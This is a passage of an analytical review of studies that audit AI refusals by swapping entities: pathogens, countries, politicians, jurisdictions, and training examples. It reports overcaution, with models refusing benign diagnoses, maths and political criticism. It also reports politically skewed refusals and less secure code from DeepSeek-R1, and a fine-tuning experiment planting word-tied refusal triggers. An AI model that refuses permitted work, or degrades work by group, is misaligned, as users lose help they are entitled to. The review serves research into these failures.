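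The researchers don't name one theme in the highest-risk group, which has 12 prompts. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered six. If the experts are right about the danger, a principle about catastrophic harm should have covered this theme. It seems more likely that the subject was missing from the developers' examples or filters, though some developers may have judged the theme less dangerous than the experts did.

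### How much the filters account for

Most of the Claude results above probably reflect a filter rather than the model's refusal training. The judges gave the same reason code to 99.8 percent of the 2,223 Claude refusals in the main part of *RefusalBench*. In the separate set of 15 harmful prompts, the provider's content filter produced every Claude refusal.

An experiment with system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, supports this interpretation. On a subset of 36 prompts, Weidener and colleagues told five models to refuse whenever in doubt. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from under 1 percent to 87 percent. Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 81 percent, as one would expect if its refusals came from a filter that the instruction didn't affect.

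When another system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work, Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 42 to 62 percent. The subset has only 12 benign prompts, so a few of them could account for the rise. But the result resembles the earlier finding that invoking legal authority made small models refuse more harmless requests.

Wintermute and colleagues separated the danger of a task from its wording more clearly. Their benchmark has 61 routine research tasks, many containing words such as "pathogen", and 46 tasks with a hazard hidden in an attached data file. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent for the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent for the hidden hazards. Filters caused most of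 the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 percent.

The researchers conclude that refusals follow the surface language of a request rather than the biology. They base this partly on a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the 16 combinations. That is weak support, because a system that is strict for any reason will tend to refuse more of both kinds of request. They also wrote the hidden-hazard tasks to avoid alarming words, so the design favours the result they found. A model may also miss a hazard because it can't interpret the data file.

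Even so, the contrast with *RefusalBench* is informative because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 appear in both studies. These two systems refuse dangerous requests more often than benign ones when the target's name or description makes the danger visible, but most systems do the reverse when the danger is only in the data. This pattern fits a filter that responds to words much better than it fits a principle about biological harm. Grok 4.6, a later model, may do better. LatchBio, a company that helped build the benchmark, reports that Grok 4.6's refusals come mostly from the model itself and depend on the purpose of the task.

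Filters can also block biology that has nothing to do with weapons. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model through its public interface on eight sets of medical questions. It refused 17 percent of the medical exam questions in MedQA and 1,115 of 1,122 requests to diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of the text questions. Every refused diagnosis request returned a block with no text, which suggests that a filter stopped it.

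When the researchers reworded the diagnosis request, the filter still blocked 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. It blocked 99.7 percent in a collection made up mainly of inherited metabolic diseases and 48.8 percent in one where most of the answered cases were autoimmune. The article attributes these rates to the original wording, but the underlying counts add up to 1,011, so the rates must come from the reworded version.

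Swapping one disease for another in this prompt would therefore produce many flips caused by the filter. But the disease didn't always determine the outcome. Of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same collection, two received a diagnosis and the filter blocked one.

### Shifts within weeks

Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same model names, prompts and scoring. The table shows the share of hazardous prompts each model refused.

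| Model | May | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |

Gemini's rise almost certainly came from a new filter. Blocks by the provider's interface went from none of its refusals in May to nearly all of them in July. The share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 points, so the filter separated harmful from harmless requests well, at least on this benchmark. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the organisation behind the benchmark, also treats the other changes as signs that developers are adjusting their safeguards. That is plausible, but the published results don't identify what changed for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20.

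These shifts make the *RefusalBench* scores, which come from May, out of date. Grok 4.20 had the best J then, but its refusals of hazardous prompts on *BioTIER* fell by 12 points soon afterwards, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original panel. The live leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* includes newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57 percent of benign prompts, 93 percent of borderline ones and 100 percent of dual-use ones, which gives a J of 0.43, up from 0.23 for Opus 4.7. Two of the three judges had changed by then, so the improvement is approximate. The leaderboard's own J uses the 15 openly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use tier, which gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 0.92 instead of 0.13.

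More frequent testing suggests that safeguards often stay stable for a while and then change abruptly. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' scores were flat between 6 October and 5 November. The exception was an Anthropic model, which jumped from answering about 37 percent of harmless prompts to about 57 percent in early November.

Users report inconsistency over even shorter periods. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes a week in which Claude Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. The post also reports that Opus 5.5 refused to review the literature on a method for preparing clinical samples, although its predecessor, Opus 5, had done so. These are single cases, and random variation between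 runs could explain some of them.

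## Swapping countries, political figures and legal jurisdictions

When an audit swaps one country for another, a model should treat both versions of the request the same way if the country is only a party to the events, such as the state whose army bombs a building. But if the country determines which law applies, the correct answer may change, and a model that answers both versions identically may be wrong about one of them. Nearly all the published research on refusals swaps the parties without changing the applicable law.

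### Exchanging the countries in a conflict

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios in which one state appears to violate international law at another's expense. They then swapped the two states and kept everything else the same, including the year (2028) and invented place names such as Eastville. The model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or argue the target's case. Half of the 32 country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, some with real countries that had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and some with fictional countries.

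Seven open models each answered 800 pairs of prompts. A judge model scored the inconsistency between the two responses from 0 to 15, adding up differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. All seven models were less consistent on the politically charged pairs than on the controls, by margins ranging from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. As a paraphrase baseline, the researchers reworded only the opening sentence. Swapping the countries raised the score above that baseline by 1.24 points for charged pairs and 0.57 for controls. Bias in the judge model probably doesn't explain the result, because hiding the country names from it lowered scores for the charged pairs by only 0.20 points more than scores for the fictional ones.

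Four of the models also refused often enough to compare. Let p be the share of responses that were full refusals and s the share of pairs in which the model fully refused only one version. Since each pair contains two responses, the share of refusals that disappeared when the countries changed places is s / (2p).

| Model | Responses fully refused (p) | Pairs with one version refused (s) | Refusals that disappeared after the exchange |
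|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 58% |

The Qwen models' refusals must depend on each country's role in the scenario. Both versions of a scenario name the same two countries, so a model that used a simple list of country names would refuse both versions or neither. GPT-OSS-120B's consistency therefore doesn't rule out such a list, since it might, for example, refuse every scenario that mentions Israel. An auditor could check by putting different country pairs into the same scenario and comparing the refusal rates.

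Much of the Qwen models' inconsistency came from disputing the scenario. In 22.3 percent of charged pairs for the smaller model and 14.2 percent for the larger, the model rejected the premise of only one version, for example by objecting that the events hadn't happened or that one party wasn't a state. No other model did this in more than 2.8 percent. Abboud and colleagues think the models correct one version because it is implausible given what they learned in training about how the two countries behave. Their follow-up tests support this. Telling the models to assume the stated facts were accurate reduced the one-sided objections and lowered the inconsistency scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax. Moving the scenarios to 2023, a year the training data covered, led to more objections.

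A model that objects to an implausible story isn't necessarily favouring a country. But the main scenarios are set in 2028, so the models had no record of events to check them against. Whatever the reason for the objection, a user who asks about one country gets less help than a user who asks about the other.

The Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, had inconsistency scores 1.63 and 2.43 points higher for scenarios involving China than for other charged pairs. The difference was at most 0.55 for the remaining models, including MiniMax, which is also Chinese. A developer's nationality therefore doesn't predict the pattern by itself.

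### Leaders and dissidents

Models often refuse more requests about political figures from their developer's home country than about those from elsewhere. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and military figures, in up to six languages. Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 responses were refusals, but DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often for people born in China than for those born elsewhere. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often for people born in Russia, and Gemini with its default filters refused most often for people from the United States and other developed countries.

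The form of some refusals suggests that they came from a filter. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned errors, while GigaChat and YandexGPT often repeated the same stock reply to different questions. Gemini returned far more errors with its default filters than with the optional ones turned off, though the two runs also used different versions of the model.

Refusal rates also varied with the language of the request. Both Russian models refused most often in Russian, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese than in other languages. An auditor who changes the politician and the language at the same time can't tell which change caused a refusal.

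Counting refusals can also miss what a model leaves out of its answers. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it often omitted praise or accusations that at least 80 percent of the models had mentioned. This evidence is only suggestive, because just 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any praise or accusation that so many models mentioned.

The politicians in this study aren't matched pairs. The people born in one country include both its rulers and their opponents, and they may be more or less famous than the people born in another. Some of the refusals were also statements that the model had no information about the person. A tighter test would match people by role. For example, DeepSeek refused to discuss Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while imprisoned in China. An auditor could ask the same question about Narges Mohammadi, who was in prison in Iran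 when she won the prize.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations for most models. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. Asking in English lowered refusals somewhat, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese-language training text doesn't fully explain that difference.

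Thirty of the study's questions serve as something like a contrast test because they cover topics that the Chinese government lets people discuss. The Chinese models refused these much less often, so they weren't refusing everything about politics. Pan and Xu suspect that companies restrict their models to comply with regulations that took effect in August 2023. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before then, refused least. Pan and Xu warn that this comparison can't establish the cause, since ChatGLM also came from an academic group. Every question concerns China, so the study can't show whether the models would refuse as often when asked about a protest or a dissident in Vietnam.

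Models may also refuse to criticise governments other than that of their developer's country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models, including several from American companies, by asking for critical material such as protest flyers and poems about governments and leaders around the world. The board is an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, and Meta's models were among those tested. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries that permit free expression and 34 percent about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King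 Charles, but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

A principle about political criticism wouldn't produce this gap unless it included obeying laws against insulting a ruler. Thailand has such a law, and a warning about it could be useful to someone living there. But a user in Canada who asks for a poem about the Thai king doesn't face that legal danger. An auditor could test whether the law explains the refusals by changing the leader and the user's stated location independently. If the model refuses wherever the user lives, concern for the user's legal safety can't be the reason.

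The gap could arise without a deliberate policy, and the Oversight Board leaves open whether developers intended it. When governments suppress criticism, less of it appears in training text. A model that had seen little mockery of a particular king might treat a request to mock him as unusual, which would fit graded association.

### Paired prompts from OpenAI and Anthropic

Two developers published tests of political balance in late 2025 that count refusals. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an equally charged conservative one. Another model grades each response for five faults, one of which is refusing a political question without good reason. OpenAI found that such refusals were rare and that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than the company's earlier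 models.

This test isn't a substitution audit, because the five questions on a topic can differ in substance. In one set, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, while the charged conservative question is why so many young women are "brainwashed" against having children. A difference between the responses could reflect the slant, the tone or the question itself.

Anthropic's pairs are more closely matched. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* describes a pair in which one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. A grader compares the two responses directly, so it can detect a partial refusal in which one side gets three full paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

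Graders don't always agree on such cases. Anthropic used Claude as its main grader and checked 250 prompts with GPT-5. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two disagreed most about Llama 4's responses. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

Choosing the pairs also requires judging which positions deserve an equally good case. Expecting equally good cases is reasonable for a contested health policy, but less so when one side relies on a factual error. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that political bias has no agreed definition. Anthropic has kept using the test, and its *Transparency Hub* lists it among the evaluations of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

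### Places and groups that are irrelevant to the task

In all of these tests, politics is part of the request. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike instead gave DeepSeek-R1 ordinary programming tasks and mentioned a place or group irrelevant to the code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 tasks, each combined with 121 descriptions of who the code was for. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, which produced 30,250 responses. It ran the public weights directly, so no filter could affect the results.

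DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of the time when the code was for an organisation run by Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Western models almost always wrote the code. In some cases DeepSeek-R1's reasoning called Falun Gong "a sensitive group", turned to the technical work and set out a detailed plan, but its answer was a one-sentence refusal. These refusals look much more like the result of a trigger, or at least a strong association with the name, because the tasks were the same for every customer and a principle about harmful code wouldn't produce the difference.

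CrowdStrike also found that the code had security flaws 19 percent of the time with no description and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that political training may have attached negative associations to certain names, which then affected unrelated work.

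In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking result. The Tibet figure covers one very specific customer, and the company gives no rate for Taiwan, for Hong Kong or for Tibet in general.

The numbers support this suspicion. Each description received 250 responses, so 27.2 percent is 68 of them. If the baseline also came from 250 responses, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 1.4 percent of the time. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, one or two should show such a rise even if none had any effect. CrowdStrike says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong made code significantly less secure, but doesn't give the averages.

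CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer part of the objection. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 12 general settings (counting "no setting") and 9 places or groups (counting "none"). Pairing every general setting with every place or group, then adding the named organisations, gives 12 × 9 + 13 = 121, the number of descriptions. If that was the design, CrowdStrike has 3,000 responses that mention Tibet, enough for a much more reliable average than a single setting provides.

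The list also lacks places that would show what it is about Tibet that matters. Apart from the United States, every location on it is politically sensitive in China. Four additions would help:

| Control place | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Bhutan | the model writes worse code for any small or remote Himalayan place |
| Hunan, an ordinary Chinese province | any location in China has the effect |
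| Catalonia | any region with an independence movement has the effect |
| Xizang, China's official name for Tibet | the effect depends on the word rather than the place |

If code for Bhutan, Hunan and Catalonia were as secure as the baseline and code for Tibet weren't, the objection would be much weaker. The Falun Gong refusals need a similar comparison with another religious movement, but a 45 percent refusal rate is too high to be an accident of selection.

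### When the law should change the answer

Requests about cannabis, gambling, abortion and professional advice are obvious candidates for a jurisdiction swap, but there seem to be no published refusal tests that change only the place whose law applies. The closest studies measure accuracy instead of refusals. *Place Matters* (2025) inserts Los Angeles, London or Sydney into the same legal query and checks whether the model invents laws. *CrossLex* (2026) uses matched facts that have different expected answers under Chinese, Canadian and German law, and bans terms that would reveal the jurisdiction. An auditor could use either design to test refusals.

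Mental health law provides a worked example. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) points out that many US jurisdictions allow hospitals to detain patients mainly because of an imminent risk of harm. Under Australian law, the decision also depends on a clinical assessment, the need for treatment and whether the patient's capacity to make decisions is impaired. Suppose a trainee psychiatrist asks, "Can we detain a patient who is an imminent danger to others but understands the treatment and refuses it?"

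| Jurisdiction in the prompt | Expected answer | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A US state that relies mainly on imminent risk | probably yes, subject to the state's procedures | refusing because the question involves danger or coercion |
| An Australian state | risk alone doesn't settle it, and the patient's apparent capacity weighs against detention | applying the American test |
| None | it depends on the jurisdiction, so the model should ask or explain the differences | assuming a country without mentioning it |

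The model shouldn't refuse any of these versions, although its advice should change. An audit that recorded only refusals would miss the error if a model applied American law everywhere. Such an error is realistic. When Shen and colleagues told 14 models to answer in an Australian context, nearly all of them sometimes referred to American institutions or services, such as a US suicide hotline.

Changing the jurisdiction in a question about cannabis can change whether a model should refuse. If a user asks for help growing a few plants at home, a model whose principle is to avoid assisting crimes should help where growing them is legal and may decline where it isn't. As with unfamiliar pathogens, a second version of the question that states the law helps rule out ignorance as the reason for a refusal. A model that still refuses after being told that growing is legal may be reacting to the word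 "cannabis".

Stating the law is especially important for less familiar legal systems. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models correctly answered 89 to 93 percent of questions about the European Union's data protection law, but only 29 to 46 percent about Saudi Arabia's. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little consistent difference. Without testing a model's accuracy on Saudi law, an auditor could mistake its errors about that law for a stricter or looser policy on Saudi users.

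Language matters more when the prompt doesn't name a country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that American models assumed American institutions in 43 percent of their answers in English and under 1 percent of those in Chinese. Chinese models assumed Chinese institutions in 51 percent of their answers in Chinese and 3 percent of those in English. Translating a legal question that doesn't name a country can therefore accidentally change the jurisdiction the model assumes.

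Legal language can also raise refusals regardless of which law applies. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found this with *OR-Bench* prompts and with 30 real legal documents. In the test on documents, adding a prefix that mentioned a supreme court raised Llama 3.1's refusals from 3 to 16 in English, but only from 3 to 4 in German. Auditors should therefore compare prompts that differ only in the jurisdiction they name, rather than a prompt that names a jurisdiction with one that doesn't.

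### Whether models weigh a rule's legitimacy

A model's refusals could follow the law perfectly and still reflect a poor principle, because some laws don't deserve obedience. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models consider this. They used 1,290 invented cases in which someone asks for help getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule is fair and a legitimate authority applies it properly. In the others, the authority is illegitimate, the rule is unjust or absurd, officials apply it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. The authorities range from national governments to landlords.

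Across 18 model configurations, the models gave usable help in 24.6 percent of the cases where breaking the rule was justified and 4.2 percent of the controls. A pure reaction to rule-breaking language wouldn't explain this difference, so the models took some account of legitimacy. They helped most often (32.9 percent) when the authority was illegitimate. But they withheld the requested help in three quarters of the justified cases, including some where they offered sympathy or legal alternatives. Other audits would label some of these responses partial refusals.

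Some of the requests were for information that could itself be dangerous, such as how to defeat a security system. Without those cases, the refusal rate was 59.6 percent and the gap between justified cases and controls widened to 33.3 points. In the potentially dangerous cases, the gap was only 9.2 points. Legitimacy apparently mattered most when the model had no separate reason to refuse.

Models often discussed whether a rule was fair and then declined anyway. The automated judge identified such discussion in 57.5 percent of the justified cases, though human reviewers thought it counted too many responses. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about legitimacy but that refusal training overrides the result. Alternatively, a model may accept the user's argument but not their account of the facts, since it can't verify that account and someone evading a fair rule has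 good reason to describe it as unfair.

Comparing models requires care because their overall willingness to help varies so much. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8 percent of justified cases, while Grok 4 helped with 58.0 percent of justified cases and 33.5 percent of controls. Grok's gap of 24.5 points is larger than the average of 20.3, but this alone doesn't show that it is better at recognising bad rules. Its odds of helping were only about 2.7 times as high in justified cases as in controls, compared with 7.4 times for all the models together.

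These cases also differ in more than legitimacy, since each has its own story, rule and method of evasion. A matched pair could keep the same request, from a journalist who wants help getting an article past a publication ban, and change only who imposed the ban and why. In one version, a court might have imposed a brief ban to protect a child witness, and in the other, a military government might have imposed one to hide a massacre. A model that refused both would be treating any ban as sufficient reason to refuse, much as the models in the Oversight Board's test may have done with laws against criticising rulers.

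## Fine-tuning experiments where the training examples are known

The audits of medicines, groups, pathogens and countries all tested finished models, so a refusal about an unfamiliar entity might only mean that the developer's training examples included it. A fine-tuning experiment removes most of this doubt because the researchers choose the training examples and then test the model on something they left out.

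Some doubt remains because the model starts with whatever it learned earlier. A base model has read web pages in which people decline requests, and an "uncensored" model has been trained to stop refusing, perhaps incompletely. Measuring the refusal rate before and after fine-tuning removes most of this doubt. Scale is a bigger limitation, since most of these experiments use models of around 8 billion parameters, some with only about 250 harmful requests, while commercial developers train far larger models on more varied data. Researchers can therefore use the experiments to learn what refusal training is able to teach, but not to determine what a particular company's model learned from it.

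### Harmless requests with the harm taken out

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from about 250 harmful requests while keeping everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally to retrieve them. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the harmless version, they tried again. They call these harmless versions *refusal triggers*. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels of change. Level 1 changed only the wording, level 2 could drop one detail, and level 3 could drop several. At level 3, the filing cabinet request became a question about obtaining documents safely from an office, with no mention of the cabinet.

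They fine-tuned an uncensored Llama 3 model on the harmful requests paired with refusals. One run used only these examples. In the other, they mixed in harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection, and set the weight α on the harmful examples to 0.2. The table shows how often the model then refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | Harmful examples only | Mixed examples |
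|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, rest kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2, one detail may go | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3, several details may go | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model that had learned a principle would have answered nearly all of these. A model matching exact phrases should have improved sharply at level 1, where the phrases changed, but the rate in the mixed run fell by less than a point. It fell much further once the people, objects and events started to disappear from the request. Graded association predicts that pattern, with resemblance depending more on the request's content than on its wording.

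A Llama 2 model trained in a slightly different way gave a similar result, with its rate falling from 66.9 to 31.7 percent. Some of that drop existed before training, since the untrained model's rate also fell, from 22.2 to 3.2 percent. Subtracting the untrained model's rates leaves a drop from about 45 points to about 29.

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues then paired 248 of the cleaned-up requests with ordinary answers, replaced the roughly 22,000 Alpaca instructions with these pairs, and trained the uncensored Llama 3 model again.

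| Requests | Before training | About 22,000 generic harmless examples | 248 matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user questions (Koala), refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K), refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| *OR-Bench* hard set, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests (SorryBench), answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

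The matched examples worked far better against over-refusal than almost ninety times as many generic ones, but they made the model somewhat less safe. The article's text says that they brought over-refusal below its level before training, but in the article's own figures over-refusal is above that level on every test.

Xue and colleagues suggest that database terms such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous in other settings. That might explain the SQL refusals, but not those in the maths row, because a school maths problem contains nothing similar. If the generic run used the same weighting as the mixed run in the first table, the model refused arithmetic more often than it refused the cleaned-up crimes, so resemblance to a harmful request can't fully explain its refusals. Perhaps the model learned to tell the two datasets apart, answering whatever looked like an Alpaca instruction and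 refusing everything else. Matched examples would prevent this, because the harmful and harmless requests would differ only in the harm.

Less closely matched examples worked much less well. The model refused 54.6 percent of the Koala questions when the harmless data were level 2 rewrites and 60.3 percent when they were level 3 rewrites, about as many as with Alpaca. Both explanations are consistent with this result, because the rewriting changed both the content and the style of the requests.

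Reinforcement learning gave a clearer pattern. With generic harmless examples, the model refused no maths problems and only 6.7 percent of the Koala questions, but 98.5 percent of the *OR-Bench* hard set, so the alarming content clearly mattered. Matched examples lowered the *OR-Bench* figure to 57.1 percent, which is still very high for prompts that all deserve an answer.

### Refusal phrases and single words

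The form of the refusals in the training data also affects what a model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned base models (which have had no instruction training) on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Only the target responses changed between runs. The table shows how many of the safe prompts in *XSTest* the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models answered.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Safe prompts answered |
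|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then explanation | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% |
| One of 15 different refusal phrases, then explanation | 55% |
| Explanation, then refusal phrase | 60% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation only, naming what the user asked for | 80% |

All of these models complied with 2 to 6 percent of the plainly harmful requests, so the gains on safe prompts did little to weaken refusals of harmful ones. The first and last conditions in the table ranked in the same order for Mistral-7B.

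In the second row, putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of the explanations did nearly as much damage as a refusal phrase, even though it has nothing to do with safety. The damage seems to come from the fixed opening. If every harmful request leads to the same first words, the model can determine how to respond at the first word, and a crude cue like "shoot" or "kill" may be enough for that. An explanation without a fixed opening has to begin differently each time, which makes the crude cue less useful. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the intermediate result for 15 varied phrases.

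The same article also contains the closest thing to a deliberately planted trigger. The researchers trained five models, one for each of the words drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. In each model's training data, the refusal phrase appeared only in responses to requests containing that model's word, about 51 of the 256, and the other responses were plain explanations. The researchers then asked each model 50 harmless questions for each of the five words.

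| Word in the harmless question | Answered, refusal phrase tied to this word | Answered, phrase tied to another word (average) |
|---|---|---|
| drug | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 72% | 88.5% |

For each of the five trigger words, the model trained with that word as its trigger answered the fewest harmless questions using it. If the pairing had no effect, this would happen for all five words roughly once in 3,000 tries. So about 51 examples can make a model more likely to refuse questions that use a particular word. The average effect is only 11 points, though, and the model with "shoot" as its trigger still answered most harmless questions about shooting, so the training made refusals more likely without creating a strict list of triggers.

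The model trained on explanations alone answered 60 percent of the money questions. That rate falls by 24 points when the phrase is tied to "money", but it also falls by 18 points when the phrase is tied to any of the other four words. Only the remaining 6 points, or three questions out of 50, are specific to "money".

### From political manipulation to other harms

If a model learns a principle about harm from examples on one topic, it should also become safer on other topics. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like this effect. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. They trained it on its own refusals to about 40,000 harmful political requests, after a guard model had checked the refusals.

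After training on these refusals alone, the model refused 84.8 percent of new harmful political requests, up from 9.5 percent. On three general benchmarks of harmful requests, its unsafe responses fell from 26.3 percent to 0.1 percent. The model had apparently generalised from propaganda to other kinds of harm. But it also refused 74 percent of safe *XSTest* prompts, up from 2 percent.

The benchmarks count any refusal as safe, so a model that had learned to refuse nearly everything would score almost perfectly. These numbers therefore can't distinguish a learned principle from blanket refusal. Nothing in the training discouraged blanket refusal, because this run included no harmless examples. The run in which Xue and colleagues' model refused 96 to 100 percent of harmless requests also had none.

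Of the harmful requests that the original model had handled unsafely, the trained model stopped giving unsafe responses to about 99.5 percent (1 − 0.0014/0.2626). Of the safe prompts that the original had answered, it refused about 73 percent (0.72/0.98). The trained model therefore still treated the two groups somewhat differently. But a model that simply refused more as requests looked worse would produce the same gap, because the *XSTest* prompts are alarming only in some of their words, while the harmful benchmarks are alarming throughout. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that the transfer is inseparable from the rise in false refusals.

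For comparison, they cite published results for ThinkSafe, the method they built on, which trains the same model on many kinds of harmful requests. The trained model's unsafe rate averaged 5.6 percent on the same three benchmarks, and it refused only 1.2 percent of the safe prompts, so a model can become much safer without refusing everything. This doesn't show transfer either, because ThinkSafe's training data covered the same broad kinds of harm as the tests.

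To teach the model where to stop, López-Ávila and colleagues trained it on contrast pairs they call boundary pairs. The two requests in a pair share a political subject but differ in what the user wants done with it. They added about 5,000 harmless requests of this kind to the training set and tested the model on 1,539 held-out pairs.

| Held-out requests | Refused without boundary data | Refused with boundary data |
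|---|---|---|
| Harmless side | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful side | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Difference (harmful minus harmless) | 58.9 points | 83.6 points |

The model answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm, but the model clearly separates the two kinds of request more sharply, which a model that refused everything couldn't do. This comparison comes from a different run than the one with 74 percent false refusals, so it doesn't show that boundary pairs would have fixed that problem. The training and test pairs also came from the same generator, and the researchers haven't completed a check for near-duplicates between the two sets.

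The obvious follow-up is to test whether safety on other topics survives once the false refusals are gone. There is a hint that some of it does. In runs that included general harmless requests, replacing answers borrowed from another dataset with the model's own checked answers cut false refusals on *XSTest* from 15.2 to 5.2 percent, and the researchers describe the rise in unsafe responses that came with it as modest. They also built a matching dataset about religion but report no experiment with it. Training on political manipulation and testing on religious manipulation, with matched harmless requests in both, would be a substitution audit at the level of whole topics.

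### New entities in a familiar request

The experiment closest to a true held-out entity test used drug names. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, each paired with a clear rejection. They then tested the models on cancer drugs absent from the training data, and on singers, writers and places with two names.

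Before training, GPT-4o-mini rejected 12 of the 100 cancer-drug requests and Llama3-8B rejected 30. After training, they rejected 100 and 99, respectively. GPT-4o-mini also gave the right reason, that both names refer to the same thing, in 79 of these cases, and Llama3-8B did so in 70. Results for the other three categories were similar. A list of drug names could not explain these results, especially those for writers and their pseudonyms.

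The check for over-refusal is less reassuring. Of 20 valid requests, the trained GPT-4o-mini turned down 5 and Llama3-8B turned down 8. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance because the models explained why they had declined. The models' refusal rates for the two kinds of request still differed by 75 and 59 points, so they weren't refusing everything. Those gaps are rough because there were only 20 valid requests.

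The models may also have learned to reject the form of the request. People who ask why one thing is better than another usually name two different things, but in the training data both names always referred to the same drug and the answer was always a rejection. A control that kept the form but made the premise true would settle this, for example by asking why acetaminophen is gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen. A model would answer if it had learned to check whether the names refer to the same drug, but not if it had learned to reject comparisons.

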